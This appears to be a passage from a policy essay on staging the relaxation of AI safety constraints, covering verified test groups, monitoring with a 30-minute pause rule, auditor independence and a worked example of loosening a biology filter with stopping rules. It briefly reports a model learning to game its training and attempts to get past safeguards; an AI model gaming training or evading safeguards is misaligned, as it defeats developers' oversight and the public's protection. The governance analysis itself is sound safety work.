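A developer that wants to relax a constraint should first write down what evidence would justify doing so. In April 2026, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its usual job. Most teams had met theirs by early summer. But during this work, Anthropic largely overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the incidents happened. Meeting every criterion shows only that staff have dealt with the listed problems, so one criterion should require someone else to try hard to find others.

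The developer can then relax the constraint for a small group whose identities it has verified. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a few testers first, and then to approved defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

While the group is small, the developer should look for warning signs of serious harm, such as successful attempts to get past the remaining safeguards. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring each successful method by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A developer could decide in advance which score would make it restore the constraint.

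A developer that relaxes a constraint must also be able to restore it quickly. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Anthropic used a simpler method in February 2026, when it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training. It went back to a saved version of the model and discarded three days of work.

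People who benefit from the relaxation shouldn't judge whether it is going well. Anthropic found that its own reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

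Irreversible steps, above all publishing a model's parameters, should come last. Dismissing the team that maintains a filter is also hard to undo, because the developer may need months to rebuild the team.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer's filter blocks almost all biology questions, and the developer wants to allow questions about ordinary laboratory methods. The filter blocks 20 harmless questions a month from each verified biologist, and each blocked question costs $50. Relaxing the filter is therefore worth $1,000 a month per biologist.

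The danger is a "serious answer", one that gives a user real help with a weapon that they couldn't have got elsewhere. Specialists estimate a one in 1,000 chance that such an answer leads to an attack causing $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm from each serious answer is $1 million. Relaxing the filter breaks even at one serious answer per 1,000 user-months, and the developer decides that one per 10,000 would be clearly acceptable. The developer counts serious answers rather than attacks because attacks might take years to show up.

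The first group has 1,000 verified biologists and runs for six months, or 6,000 user-months. Independent reviewers read the conversations that monitors flag. To measure how much this process misses, hired testers plant some serious answers, and the reviewers find half of them. At the break-even rate, the biologists would receive six serious answers and the reviewers would find three on average, compared with 0.3 at the acceptable rate.

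The developer sets its stopping rule before the trial begins:

| Serious answers found | What the developer does | Chance at the acceptable rate | Chance at the break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moves to a larger group | 74% | 5% |
| One | Investigates and repeats the trial with a group of the same size | 22% | 15% |
| Two or more | Restores the filter at once | 4% | 80% |

A small group limits the damage if the developer has badly misjudged the danger. Suppose the true rate is one in 100, ten times the break-even rate. The group would receive ten serious answers a month, and the reviewers would find five of them, the second after about 12 days on average. If each review takes a week, about six serious answers would get through before the developer restored the filter, for an expected harm of about $6 million. If the developer had started with 100,000 users, about 230 would get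 through during the week of review alone, for an expected harm of $230 million.

If the reviewers find nothing in the first trial, the developer can let in 10,000 verified biologists for another six months. The reviewers would then find about three serious answers at the acceptable rate and about 30 at the break-even rate, so the developer could restore the filter if the reviewers find ten. That would happen in only about one trial in 900 at the acceptable rate, but after about two months at the break-even rate.

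Even two clean trials wouldn't justify relaxing the filter for everyone, because verified biologists are much less likely than strangers to want a weapon. The third group should be a random 1 per cent of ordinary accounts, with the count starting again from zero. The developer should choose from accounts that existed before it announced the trial, because otherwise attackers could open hundreds of new ones in the hope of being selected.

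The main drawback is that three six-month steps take 18 months, and developers often replace their models sooner than that. The developer would have to start again with a more capable model, unless tests named in advance show that it is no better at the relevant biology. The developer could finish sooner by admitting 6,000 biologists for one month, which gives the same number of user-months as the first trial. But if the true rate were one in 100, about 14 serious answers would get through in the week that review takes, compared with about two in the smaller group. Reviewing within a day would cut the 14 to two, so a developer that wants to move faster should pay for more reviewers.

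None of these trials would show that publishing the model's parameters is safe, because all three groups used the model with monitoring and its other safeguards in place. The developer would need separate tests in which specialists remove the safety training and retrain the model as an attacker would. If those tests wrongly indicated that publishing was safe, a stopping rule couldn't help, because the developer can't recall parameters once they are published.
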